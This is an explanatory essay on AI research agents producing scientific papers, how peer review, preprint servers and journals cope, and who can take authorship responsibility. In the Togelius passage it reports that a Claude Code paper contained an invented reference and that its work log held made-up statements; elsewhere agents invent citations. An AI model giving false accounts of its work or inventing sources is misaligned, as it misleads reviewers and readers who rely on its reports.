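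A stronger result came from Zochi, a research agent built by the company Intology. In 2025 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the leading conference on language processing, accepted a Zochi paper on weaknesses in chatbots' safeguards into its main proceedings. Intology says that the conference accepted 21.3% of submissions the previous year and that the paper's final score put it in the top 8.2% of submissions. An ICLR workshop had accepted an earlier version.

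Intology says that Zochi passed peer review "independently", but its announcement describes a lot of human help. People chose the research area, made the figures, formatted citations and fixed small errors. They checked all the results and code over several rounds before submitting. People also wrote the response to the reviewers, without using Zochi. Human researchers were the paper's authors and took responsibility for it. The announcement doesn't mention anyone telling the reviewers that an AI system had done the research.

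Zochi's paper is good evidence that an agent can produce work that a selective conference will accept, but poor evidence that peer review can work without a human author. ACL's reviewers put their questions to people who had checked the code and had their own reputations at stake, much like a supervisor answering for a student. Neither of the two best-known acceptances tested the hardest part of peer review, because nobody questioned the author at the workshop and the people who answered at ACL had not done most of the research.

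### Papers that stopped before review

Benjamin Skuse, a journalist writing for the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, tested the checks a journal makes before peer review. 林 (2026) reports in *記者用AI產出兩篇科學稿，IEEE期刊預檢發現引用問題* that Skuse used AI to produce two papers about optical solitons, which are pulses or beams of light that keep their shape as they travel. He then gave them to the journal *IEEE Access* to check, with the agreement of the executive editor, Jenny Mahoney.

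Skuse used the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini to make the first paper, which described research nobody had done. Making it took more than 20 prompts, according to Head Topics' *AI生成論文のIEEE Access投稿失敗と科学プロセスの変革*. One screening tool flagged 12 references as invented, and another could not verify 24. Gaetano Assanto, a soliton researcher who read the paper for Skuse, thought it looked professional but doubted some of the physics.

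The second paper came from FARS, a research agent that had already written many others. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026) reports that FARS produced over 166 papers in a single continuous run that began in February 2026. The developers' paper, *FARS* (2026), describes separate stages for ideas, planning, experiments and writing, which pass work to each other through shared files. FARS wrote Skuse a proposal in 21 minutes and finished the paper within a day. Unlike the chatbots, it ran actual computational experiments, though nobody has independently checked the results. Skuse deleted the statement that an automated system had produced the paper and put his own name on the paper.

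This time the screening found no invented references. Mahoney said the journal would still reject the paper because it relied so heavily on preprints, papers made public before peer review. She also noticed meaningless labels and other oddities in the figures, which the screening software had missed.

The test supports Head Topics' conclusion that such papers still have trouble getting past publishers' automatic checks, but not its conclusion that they have trouble getting past reviewers, since neither paper reached one. Mahoney also knew that she was handling a test, and a busy editor might have been less observant. A later version of FARS could meet her objections to the second paper by citing published articles and drawing cleaner graphs, without doing any better research.

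In *Project Rachel*, Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal (2025) published more than ten AI-generated papers without sending them to reviewers. The researchers invented a scholar called Rachel So, gave her a Google Scholar profile, and began publishing under her name in March 2025, on subjects such as AI authorship and publishing ethics. Each paper stated that Rachel So was an AI scientist. Journals and preprint servers would not accept an AI author, so the researchers put the papers on an ordinary website where Google Scholar could find them.

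Within months, a bachelor's student in Sweden had cited one of the papers, and the journal *PeerJ Computer Science* had invited Rachel So to review a manuscript. The team declined. The editor apparently didn't realise that Rachel So was not a person, although every one of her papers stated this. That is awkward for journals that rely on reviewers being peers, but one citation and one invitation are thin evidence, and Monperrus and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is a single case.

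### How much does an acceptance show?

Acceptance depends first on how selective the venue is. The ICLR workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Scientific American that a mediocre graduate student could get one paper in three accepted at such a workshop. If each of the three papers had a 70% chance, one or none would be accepted about 22% of the time. This supports her view, since the result is plausible for an average author and rather more likely for a below-average one.

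Some venues accept papers even more readily. Sakana AI mentions another group's partly AI-written papers at an ICLR track for very short papers. The track, which aims to be inclusive, accepted them even though reviewers on average recommended rejection. Predatory journals are the least selective, charging authors a fee and publishing almost anything. Pascual Diago, a mathematician at the University of Valencia, sent one an AI-generated article about pregnant women craving prime numbers. He told The Scientist that he had cited authors with names like Cheatillo so that nobody could miss the joke. *Un profesor de la UV desenmascara a una revista científica 'fake'* (Tortajada, 2026) reports that the journal called the article "interesting" and "well written", billed him $2,949, and published it although he never paid.

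Luck also affects which papers selective venues accept. Lu and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. By their figures, one committee rejected 52% of the papers that the other accepted. Zochi's high score makes a fluke less likely, but the score comes from one set of reviewers judging one paper.

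In May 2026 Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University who had been one of *Nature*'s referees for the AI Scientist paper, asked Claude Code to write a paper on AI in games. It took about an hour. In *Where we're at*, a message to colleagues, Togelius (2026) called the result boring but wrote that he couldn't find any major errors and thought several conferences might well accept it. Matthew Guzdial replied after a quick scan that the results were not significant. Peter Mawhorter sent a list of 18 serious faults, then admitted that he had made up many of them because checking for them all would have taken far too long. The real ones included an invented reference and claims about the results that one of the paper's own figures contradicted. He also found made-up statements in Claude's log of its work.

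Nobody submitted the paper, so whether it would have been accepted is unknown. But an experienced referee had looked at it and missed faults that a colleague found on a cursory inspection. The *BMJ*'s reviewers also missed errors in papers written by humans, but when the author is human, readers usually assume that someone checked the statistics before submission. Mawhorter complained that nobody had checked them in this paper.

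Some claims of success rely on AI reviewers instead of human ones. *ScientistTwo* (2026) reports that 72.1% of the papers by the research agent of that name met the acceptance standard of the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system, and concludes that the agent works at an expert level. ScientistTwo starts from papers that conferences have already accepted, which gives it a considerable advantage over a system that starts from a topic. Other AI reviewers have judged other agents much less favorably. Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, had three models grade papers from five systems, and even the best, FARS, averaged between 2.14 and 2.47 out of 5. The two results come from different graders and scales, so they can't be used to rank the agents, and neither shows how a human reviewer would have decided.

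### The cases nobody announced

Most of these cases are public because the people behind them wanted publicity. Others who submit AI-written papers have good reason to keep quiet. Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that the main conference does not allow purely AI-written papers, and that conferences and journals usually lack reliable tools for detecting them. Such papers may also need little editing, since Skuse only had to delete a sentence and add his name.

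Invented references are the clearest trace that AI leaves, and reviewers miss many of them. According to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*, GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, analysed 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025 and found at least 100 invented citations in 51 of them, about 1%. At least three reviewers had read each of the 51 papers. One citation listed its authors as John Doe and Jane Smith. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) identified about 300 papers with invented references at ACL's conferences, more than 100 of them accepted at a single conference in 2025. In its final checks in 2026, ACL found over 100 more such papers among those it had accepted, and rejected them.

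These figures don't measure how much research is AI-generated. A scientist who did all her own experiments may have let a chatbot fill in her bibliography. GPTZero told Fortune (2026) that only about half of the NeurIPS papers with invented citations seemed to be AI-generated or to have involved heavy use of AI. The figures also miss AI-generated papers whose references were looked up by the agent that wrote them. The paper that FARS wrote for Skuse had no invented citations, and Monperrus and colleagues built Rachel So's software so that every source it cited existed.

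Errors of substance are harder to spot. *Theoretical Physics Slop* quotes the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim, who took a while to realise that one paper was nonsense and expects more papers to pass review because they look technically correct. Sometimes only a conversation reveals the problem. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026) reports that a journal editor talked to authors whose papers he was about to reject, and that the authors behind three of the papers could not answer basic questions about their own work.

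Estimating how many cases go unnoticed requires knowing what share editors and reviewers catch. If they have caught 100 cases, they have missed another 100 if they catch half, and 1,900 if they catch one in twenty. A conference could measure this share by planting AI-generated papers among its submissions, with the organisers' consent and without warning the reviewers, much as Schroter and colleagues planted errors at the *BMJ*. The result would apply only to the agents that made the planted papers, so it would need updating whenever a better agent came out.

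## What changes when papers cost far less to produce than to check?

Even if no editor detects an AI-generated paper, someone still has to read it. When papers took months to produce, researchers seldom wrote one that was likely to fail, so editors had fewer weak papers to sort through. Nobody designed this filter, and it let some weak papers through, but it took none of reviewers' time.

### When does a weak paper pay?

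A simple model shows how much depended on that effort. Sending a paper pays when

pV > c + qS

Here p is the chance of acceptance, and q is the chance that someone catches the author in carelessness or fraud. Producing the paper takes c hours of work. The value of acceptance to the author, V, and the penalty for being caught, S, are also measured in hours. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

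Suppose rejection carries no penalty, acceptance is worth 2,000 hours (about a year's work), and a weak paper has a 5% chance of being accepted. Submitting the paper is then worth 0.05 × 2,000 = 100 hours. A sensible author won't write it if it takes 300 hours. But if an agent produces it for one hour of the operator's time, the operator gains 99 hours on average by submitting it. A paper that takes 300 hours needs a 15% chance of acceptance to be worth submitting, while one that takes an hour needs a chance of only one in 2,000. Stricter reviewing therefore can't deter weak papers by itself. The *BMJ*'s reviewers missed about seven in ten planted errors, and no journal is likely to become strict enough to accept only one in 2,000 weak papers.

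A penalty can deter them if it is large enough. With a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty S has to reach 990 hours before the weak paper stops being worthwhile. A scientist who could lose her job risks more than that, but an operator with no reputation in the field may risk almost nothing. If he can replace a banned account in five hours, the paper still brings him a net gain of 94 hours, even when he is certain to be caught.

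Such operators may be rarer than the model implies, because an acceptance is worth a year's work only to someone who can list it on a CV under their own name. But S is also small for someone who needs one publication for a job application and then leaves research, or whose employer counts papers and never checks for retractions.

The inequality doesn't include the reviewers' time. An operator who sends 20 weak papers spends 20 hours and can expect one acceptance. If three reviewers each spend five hours on every paper, reviewing the 20 papers takes 300 hours, and the operator has no reason to care about that time.

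The work of producing a paper has not fallen equally for everyone. A field trial still takes a summer. In mathematics, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026 and said the computation behind each result averaged about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time, according to Toyo Keizai. An operator who spends one hour producing a paper with an agent and another 40 checking the agent's work has spent 41 hours, so those who check nothing save the most time.

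### What editors have counted

The most detailed figures come from *Organization Science*, a management journal whose editors studied their own files. In the editorial *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) examined 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. They report 42% more submissions from January 2024 to November 2025 than from January 2022 to November 2023, an increase about twice as large as the one during the COVID-19 pandemic. They call the earlier period "before ChatGPT", although ChatGPT came out in November 2022, about halfway through it. If AI was already adding submissions in 2023, the full increase is larger than 42%.

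The editors scored each abstract with Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. The number of submissions with little or no AI writing fell after ChatGPT's release, and those with more of it accounted for the growth. The table gives the editors' decisions since then.

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
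| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Pangram did fairly well in an independent evaluation that Gartenberg and colleagues cite. It flagged fewer than one in a thousand human texts as AI-written and missed between 0.45% and 3.8% of AI ones, though the models in that evaluation are now old. The company gave the editors research credits and technical support. The editors avoid judging single papers by their scores, and when they scored the full text of 230 manuscripts, some papers with a low-scoring abstract had a high-scoring body.

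Like counts of invented references, these scores can't show how much of the research was AI-generated. They also don't prove that AI makes a paper worse. When the editors compared papers by the same author, the AI score no longer predicted the decision, so a high score may partly indicate authors whose papers would have done poorly anyway.

Even so, the pattern fits the model. The editors rejected nearly all of the heavily AI-written papers, but that needn't discourage anyone from submitting them. If every invitation to revise led to acceptance, a submission would have a 3.2% chance of acceptance, which at V = 2,000 would still be worth 64 hours. A rejected paper can also go to another journal. The editors later found that 1.9% of the rejected papers in the top category had been published elsewhere, compared with 0.8% in the lowest. However, the 1.9% was only about eight papers, none of them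 in a selective journal.

The editors also looked for the effect of V. They identified the business schools whose publishing had shifted most towards a prominent list of journals after its rankings appeared in 2005, and matched them with schools that had responded less. After ChatGPT's release, submissions from the first group grew by about one more per school per year than submissions from the matched schools, and nearly all of the difference came from papers with AI scores above 15%. The editors warn that the shift in publishing is a noisy measure of what a school rewards, and the effect is weaker when schools in mainland China and Hong Kong are excluded.

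The journal has coped by recruiting more editors. It went from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to 60. All of them are volunteers, and some deputies now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year.

Conferences have grown faster. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, reports that the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, AAAI-26, received nearly 29,000 submissions from 75,000 authors. That was about double the previous year's number of submissions. The organisers tripled the programme committee to 28,000 people and removed papers that broke the submission rules, which left 22,977. Each of these got at least two human reviews, or about 46,000 in all, and one review from an AI system. Part of this growth must come from the popularity of AI as a subject, but preprints are increasing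 across the sciences. *Nature* expects more than 900,000 on the most popular servers in 2026, about twice as many as in 2022, according to 72news.ru's *Число научных препринтов выросло на четверть за год* (2026), though some preprints are counted more than once.

### Limiting how many papers a person can send

arXiv, the largest preprint server, doesn't peer-review papers, but volunteer moderators check that each one is of scholarly interest. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, the announcement of arXiv's new limits, explains that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce papers, and that moderators could restrain the few people who were well above it. AI has made that limit hard to locate.

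Since October 1, 2026, a person can submit up to two papers to arXiv per calendar month, with no more than three awaiting a decision at once. According to The Insider, rejected papers count towards the two because moderators had to read them too. Boboris calls the rule a stopgap. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a relatively small share of authors submits many low-quality papers and takes up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time. He said this can delay everyone else's papers by days or weeks.

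A cap on submissions limits how often one person can benefit from weak papers and gives someone with five finished papers a reason to send the best two, but it doesn't change whether a single weak paper is worth submitting. The research agent FARS produced over 166 papers in a single run. Under the cap, one person would need almost seven years to post them all on arXiv, while twenty people could do it in about four months. The cap applies only to whoever uploads the paper, so large collaborations can get around it by taking turns, as the blogger telescoper (2026) expects. Anyone with willing friends or spare accounts can also get around it.

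In the first month of the cap, arXiv received 42,152 submissions, another record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This doesn't prove the cap failed, since the number might have been higher without it, and moderators may have had fewer papers from the worst offenders. But at a maximum of two papers each, those submissions came from at least 21,000 people, so most of arXiv's growth may come from people a monthly cap hardly affects.

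A cap on people also depends on knowing who they are. Since January 2026, new arXiv authors have needed an endorsement from an established author. Before that, an academic email address was enough. The Next Web describes the change as a way to reduce submissions from accounts that exist only to publish AI-generated material, and it probably does reduce them. But it is harder on someone with a good result and no contacts, who has to persuade a stranger, while a doctoral student can ask her supervisor. The stranger may also be getting more and more similar requests from people running agents.

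Other limits apply only to certain kinds of paper. Cohen (2026), the director of the social science server SocArXiv, says the server turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025 to relieve its moderators. arXiv's computer science section now takes review articles and position papers only after they have passed peer review elsewhere, and The Decoder reports that other sections may follow. This shifts work from arXiv's moderators to journal reviewers, who are at least as busy.

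### Charging for a submission

A fee adds directly to c. To stop the weak paper in the example, it would have to be as big a deterrent as 99 hours of work. A $500 fee equals ten hours of work for an author whose time is worth $50 an hour, and 100 hours for one whose time is worth $5. The better-paid author would still gain by submitting the weak paper, while the other may be unable to submit even an excellent one because she doesn't have $500. A fee also doesn't deter authors whose grants cover it.

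Gartenberg and colleagues suggest a fee that rises with the number of papers an author has under review at the same time. Most authors would pay little, but someone who sent 20 papers at once would pay a lot. This is a much better design, although, as with the cap, a team could get around it by spreading its papers over several names. Journals from different publishers would also have to share their lists of submissions. The editors want allowances for authors with few resources and are wary of taxing people who produce a lot of good work. They offer the idea for discussion and don't recommend it outright.

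A refundable deposit looks fairer, since a serious author gets the money back, but that depends on when the journal keeps it. At *Organization Science*'s rates, a journal that kept a $500 deposit after every desk rejection would take an average of $348 from authors in the top AI category and $218 from authors in the lowest. That would do little to deter the first group and would still charge the second heavily. Desk rejection was also about 32 percentage points more common for teams based entirely in countries where English isn't the main language, after allowing for AI use and readability. The editors can't say how much of that gap reflects topic, method or style. Keeping the deposit only for something like invented references would avoid most of these problems, but an agent that looks up its references would never lose its deposit.

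Journals could instead require everyone who submits a paper to review three others. At five hours per review, the weak paper would take its author 16 hours in total. It would still be worth submitting, but its author would have replaced the 15 hours of reviewing it used. Authors without money could meet this requirement, though it would be harder for a lecturer with a heavy teaching load. But the reviews could be poor, because an operator who knows little about the field can't review its papers, and one who had an agent write the paper will be tempted to have it write the reviews too. More than 30% of *Organization Science*'s reviews already show some AI use.

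All these charges also fall on good papers that exist only because papers now take less work to produce. Suppose a nurse has an idea for a study with a 30% chance of acceptance, worth 600 hours in the model. Without assistants or research time, she would need 800 hours, so she never starts. With an agent she needs 100, including careful checking, so the paper is worth writing. A reviewer who had recently had to deal with a largely AI-generated, plagiarised paper wrote EDHEC's *Think differently* in reply to the *Organization Science* editorial. *Think differently* argues that skilled use of AI could help authors whom publishing has long excluded. The journal's data don't show this happening yet, since teams from non-English-speaking countries got no better decisions at the first screening when they used AI. But those data cover only AI writing at one management journal, and they can't show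 how many people would never have submitted without AI.

Some requirements have become easier to impose on people who submit papers. arXiv now requires a full English version of every paper, partly because submissions have grown. Another reason, according to Physics Today, is that free, adequate translation software is available. Before such software existed, the same rule would have shut out many more people.

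### Making papers cheaper to check

The other way to restore the balance is to reduce the work of reviewing. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that the effort of producing a paper used to act as a filter, and that AI has weakened this filter without making papers much easier to verify. An author works out the argument once, but every reviewer and reader who wants to check it has to reconstruct it from the prose, so saving each of them even a little work adds up.

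Ma doubts that better AI models will solve the problem, even if they make fewer mistakes and catch more. Paper mills can keep using unreliable models as long as journals and universities reward papers that merely look plausible. Better models also let one person produce many more papers, while better checking still has to be applied to each paper separately. The second argument seems weaker, because software can check many papers at once too. But an editor still has to decide what to do with the results, and editors' attention is harder to increase.

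Ma proposes that authors submit a "blueprint" along with the paper. The blueprint breaks the research into claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions, and records which ones support or contradict others. In the plant-disease paper, the claim of a two-point improvement would link to the results of four runs and to a plan that called for five, so a reviewer would notice the missing run in seconds instead of having to compare a table with a methods section pages earlier.

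Making a blueprint is meant to take authors some effort. Ma says that it requires expert judgement and that a good breakdown differs between fields. But an agent could probably fill in a passable blueprint in minutes, while a human author might need days, so using blueprints to raise c would burden human authors more than agents. A blueprint also records the author's own claims, so an agent could enter an invented result as evidence. Blueprints are more promising as a way to reject bad papers quickly, though Ma has only a prototype so far. If a reviewer needs half an hour to find a fatal flaw instead of five hours, a journal can handle many more submissions without deterring any.

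### Rewards and penalties

Gartenberg and colleagues blame universities for much of the pressure to publish, because some count papers or pay bonuses for publishing in certain journals. If promotion committees read the work instead, a weak paper might be worth 20 hours of its author's time rather than 2,000, and a 5% chance of acceptance would be worth one hour. No fee could discourage weak submissions as much, and this change wouldn't charge authors who can't afford a fee. But committees count peer-reviewed papers largely to avoid reading them, and journals can't make committees read the papers instead.

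Journals and preprint servers have more control over penalties. In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain what Dietterich called "incontrovertible evidence" that they hadn't checked a language model's output, such as invented references or a chatbot's comments left in the text. ETV Bharat (2026) reports that one offence is enough. A moderator flags the paper, a section chair must confirm the evidence, and the author can appeal. After the ban, the author can post only papers that a recognised journal or conference has already accepted.

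Such a ban deters some people more than others. Suppose a group of journals shared one, and an operator sent them two of the weak papers every month. With a 10% risk each time, the operator would have a 92% chance of being caught within a year. A year's ban would then block 24 papers at 99 hours each, or 2,376 hours, far more than the 990 needed. The ban would hardly affect someone who wanted a single publication. This fits what arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, said in a post quoted by Economist Writing Every Day, that the purpose was largely to stop novices and bad actors from trying repeatedly.

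The weak point is q. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) quotes doubts about whether arXiv's staff can look for violations on this scale. The standard of proof also catches only the careless, which protects honest authors. An operator can avoid being caught by spending a few minutes correcting the references, which leaves the experiments as unchecked as before. Lowering the standard would catch more people, including some who had done nothing wrong and had no institution to help them appeal.

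arXiv's code of conduct makes everyone who signs a paper fully responsible for all of its contents, however they were produced. A student who checked her own part carefully could therefore be barred from posting for a year because a co-author pasted in a reference that didn't exist.

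## Can a named human answer for research an AI did?

Most journals now apply much the same rule as arXiv to anyone who uses AI. The student in that example had a co-author who knew where the bad reference came from. But when an agent has done the research, the signatory may be the only person an editor can question, and may know little more about the work than the reviewers do.

### The current rules

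In a position statement, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023), which advises journals, excludes AI tools from authorship because they cannot take responsibility for a paper. COPE adds that a tool is not a legal entity, so it cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright licence. The human authors are responsible for the entire manuscript, including anything a tool produced.

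The medical editors agree, and ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* requires authors to explain in both the cover letter and the paper how they used AI, and bars them from citing AI-generated material as a primary source. Editors may sometimes treat a failure to disclose as misconduct. COPE has since backed its own position with retraction guidelines. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, COPE now advises journals to retract a paper if they cannot verify who wrote it, have serious concerns about accountability for the research, or find that the authors hid AI's involvement.

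These rules work for a scientist who used AI for part of a project, but when the agent did nearly everything, they leave the operator responsible for a paper that has no author. An operator who supplied a topic and read the finished paper has not contributed substantially to the design or the analysis, so he fails ICMJE's first condition for authorship. ICMJE also says that general supervision alone doesn't qualify anyone. The agent fails the fourth condition, on accountability.

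### Three duties

Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, call this the "no eligible authors" problem. They propose requiring people to do more of the research, so that someone qualifies as an author. They give scientists who use agents three duties.

One is oversight, which means the scientist should stay engaged throughout and treat the agent like a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher, who will make mistakes and need criticism. In the plant-disease project, someone would have looked at all five training runs before the agent wrote anything. Resnik and colleagues accept that this uses up some of the time agents save. They say some routine work, such as molecular screening or carbon dating, may become highly automated, but they think it is too early to relax oversight.

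Scientists must also disclose what the agent did, for instance whether it designed the experiments or only ran them, and give its name, version and training data. Few operators could describe the training data, since developers rarely publish it. Scientists have to disclose only substantial and deliberate uses. Véronique Kiermer, chief scientific officer of the publisher PLOS, has warned that disclosure becomes an empty formality if it extends to corrected spelling. Yet most papers with signs of AI use don't mention it, as Bradford reports in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*.

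The last duty is to answer for the research after publication, by responding to questions, sharing data and code, correcting errors and facing any allegation of misconduct. Resnik and colleagues hold the scientist morally responsible if the agent invents data. They point out that US federal rules count reckless behaviour as research misconduct, and they consider it reckless to use AI in research without reviewing its output. Recklessness is more serious than negligence, but they admit that nobody has yet drawn the line between the two for AI agents.

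They explain the scientist's responsibility with the example of a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The parent answers for the damage because the parent had a duty to watch the child and didn't. This is a fair reply to Matthias's argument that nobody can be responsible for a machine they can't predict, since the parent is responsible even without knowing which plate the child will reach for. But the parent can see the child, whereas an AI's operator may have hundreds of steps to watch in a field he doesn't know.

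### Does the person have to understand the work?

In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers without naming a human author, and several mathematicians said they could not follow many of the proofs. The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, summarising a news article in *Science*, reports opposed reactions from two bioethicists. David Resnik said that people cannot morally take responsibility for something they don't understand, so a paper should not be published if nobody understands what the AI did. Brian Earp, of the National University of Singapore, suggested that the idea of authorship may have to change, and that at least one person could act as a certifying author, who checks the final result and vouches for it.

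Earp's suggestion is part of a larger proposal to split authorship into separate roles and use different criteria for different kinds of output. In *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, Schuklenk (2026), who has edited the journal *Bioethics* for 25 years, says that Earp and colleagues give good reasons for this proposal and thinks they may be right.

Resnik's and Earp's positions are closer than they look. Robert Pennock, one of Resnik's co-authors, argued in an American Scientist essay (2024) that a scientific author's main job is to authorise a report, and that writing it matters less. He compared signing a paper to endorsing a cheque: the signatory has checked the protocols, data and calculations and will stand by them. A good certifying author would do the same. The cryptographers Ananth and Sahai have already done something similar, after a model produced the construction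 and the main ideas of a proof. Scientific American reports that they refined and verified the work and say they take responsibility for its claims.

The main disagreement is about when the checking has to start. Resnik and colleagues call it "less than ideal" for a person to audit the data or reproduce an experiment after the agent has finished. The plant-disease paper shows why. A certifier who runs the final script on its four result files will get 84.0%, exactly as reported. She could instead retrain the program from scratch. If one run in five really does collapse, five new runs would include at least one failure about 67% of the time, and ten would about 89% of the time. So late checking can work if the certifier produces new evidence, which is easy here but impossible for a field trial that ran last summer.

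Engineers have faced the same choice. The code of ethics of America's National Society of Professional Engineers forbids members to sign plans unless they directed and controlled the work, which is roughly Resnik's position. Florida lets an engineer take over and seal someone else's plans, but the engineer must be able to show that they have recreated all of the original work. Under a rule like Florida's, a person could legitimately certify a paper after the research was done, but doing so would save very little labour.

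Resnik's principle also causes trouble for human authors. Levy (2024) argues in *Responsibility is not required for authorship* that often nobody in a large medical collaboration can answer for the whole paper. The person who analysed the data may barely understand the hypothesis. One response is to read ICMJE's fourth condition leniently. Uppsala University's Ethics Blog describes a reading on which authors must help any investigation and report suspicions, but answer only for their own part. Levy thinks a lenient reading requires too little, since a research coordinator who had nothing to do with the science could arrange an investigation.

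He offers three options. Journals could drop accountability as a condition of authorship, but then they may have to admit AI systems as authors. They could enforce it strictly and move many human authors into a lesser category, which he calls "authorship-lite". Or they could hold each author accountable only for their own contribution, which would change current practice least and still exclude AI.

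Levy is right that human authors often don't understand the whole paper, but each part usually has an author who does understand it, so a large team can make authors accountable only for their own parts. A statistician's ignorance of cell biology does little harm if there is a cell biologist on the paper. With an agent's paper, the operator could answer for the topic and the certifier for the checks, but nobody could answer for the decision to drop the fifth run.

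*Ethical LLM-Assisted Research* (Stoyanov and Ilieva, 2026) sets a workable standard for how much a responsible person must understand. Researchers must understand the essential chain of evidence and inference behind a claim and be ready to defend or reconsider it, but they needn't be able to redo every technical step. They may present a claim as warranted only if people have completed the verification it needs and at least one identifiable person takes responsibility for it. Stoyanov and Ilieva also require that person to have had real control, including the power to send work back. A certifier who arrives at the end would not meet this requirement unless the operator agreed to rerun or drop whatever she objected to.

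This standard concerns the evidence for a claim, not an explanation of why the claim is true. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it works, and they acted responsibly because they understood the evidence that it relieved pain. Resnik's principle would exclude much useful science if it covered explanations too, but it is hard to dispute when it covers only evidence. The mathematics papers provoked such a sharp dispute because a proof both provides evidence for a claim and explains why it is true.

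### Four ways to sign a paper

Medical journals already have a role for someone who answers for all of the research. In *When Authorship Fails* (1997), Drummond Rennie and colleagues proposed that papers list what each contributor did and name one or more guarantors, who have made an extra effort to ensure the integrity of the whole. A guarantor has usually worked on the project, but a certifying author has not. The table compares both roles with a company and an AI system.

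| | Who can explain the work? | Who can correct it? | Who can be sanctioned? | Who gets credit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | The guarantor, who followed the project | The guarantor | The guarantor | All contributors, for their stated parts |
| Certifying author | The certifier, but only for the checks | The certifier, if the operator shares code and data | The certifier for careless checks, the operator for the release | The certifier, for checking |
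| Company | The staff who ran the agent, while they remain | The company | The company, mostly through customers and courts | The company |
| AI system | The model, as far as its log allows | The model, if someone keeps it available and submits the correction | Nobody | The AI system, which has no use for it |

A guarantor who has done the oversight that Resnik and colleagues describe passes all four tests, so journals have little reason to accept another option when such a person exists. The other three options matter for papers where nobody followed the work.

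It is hard to decide how much credit a certifying author should get. If promotion committees count certified papers like authored ones, the quickest way to build a CV will be to sign the work of other people's agents without checking it. If committees give certified papers no credit, few qualified people will certify them. Pennock has argued since 1996 that papers should list specific roles, like the credits of a film, and "certified by" could be one of them. Operators could also pay certifiers, but a certifier who depends on an operator's fees has a reason to be lenient, as auditors do with the companies that pay them.

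A company has some advantages over a person, since it can outlast its employees, keep the records and pay for corrections. OpenAI told Scientific American in August 2026 that it took responsibility for the correctness of a set of mathematical results and would update the paper within the week. But a journal has little power over such an author. OpenAI claims no academic credit for its October papers, so a ban from publishing would hurt it less than it would hurt a lecturer. Its commercial reputation is at stake, but that also gives it a reason to exaggerate. The mathematician Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's own mathematicians had tried to credit earlier work properly, but complained to the same magazine about the company's "big PR machine".

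Company authorship would also cover few papers. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, argued on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) that OpenAI belongs on the byline when it uses an internal model, but that a model becomes a tool once the public can use it. Under this rule, an outsider who solves a problem with a released model, even with a single prompt, should disclose the model's role but need not list its maker. For the papers a company does sign, ICMJE's existing rule for large research groups is suitable. It allows the group's name on the byline but requires the group to identify the members who take responsibility as authors.

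The best argument for listing the AI system as an author is accuracy, since leaving it off the byline can look like hiding a ghostwriter. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* mentions mathematicians who would sometimes credit an AI that produced a valid proof. According to the newspaper Morning Star, the physicists behind a paper on gluons, a type of subatomic particle, felt that ChatGPT had made the key breakthrough, though arXiv would not accept it as an author.

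Resnik and colleagues reply that authors must be moral agents, and that current systems show too little evidence of moral understanding or motivation. They acknowledge that philosophers dispute this, but a journal doesn't need to settle the question. An editor can't penalise a model, whatever it understands, and researchers can state in the methods section exactly what it did. This gives readers the same information as a byline without suggesting that the model will answer questions about the paper.

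### Linking the agent to its operator

Clément Vidal and Martin Monperrus, who helped to create the invented scholar Rachel So, have proposed a way for editors to find the person behind an AI agent. Many researchers have an ORCID, a number that links them to their publications and employers and distinguishes them from others with the same name. *AICID* (Vidal and Monperrus, 2026) describes an equivalent for AI systems, the AI Contributor Identifier. To get one, a human operator logs in with their own ORCID and registers the agent. The public record lists the agent's model and version, its creation date and the operator's identity. Journals' software could read the identifier and refuse the paper, send it to a special track, or tell an editor whom to contact when something goes wrong. A prototype is online.

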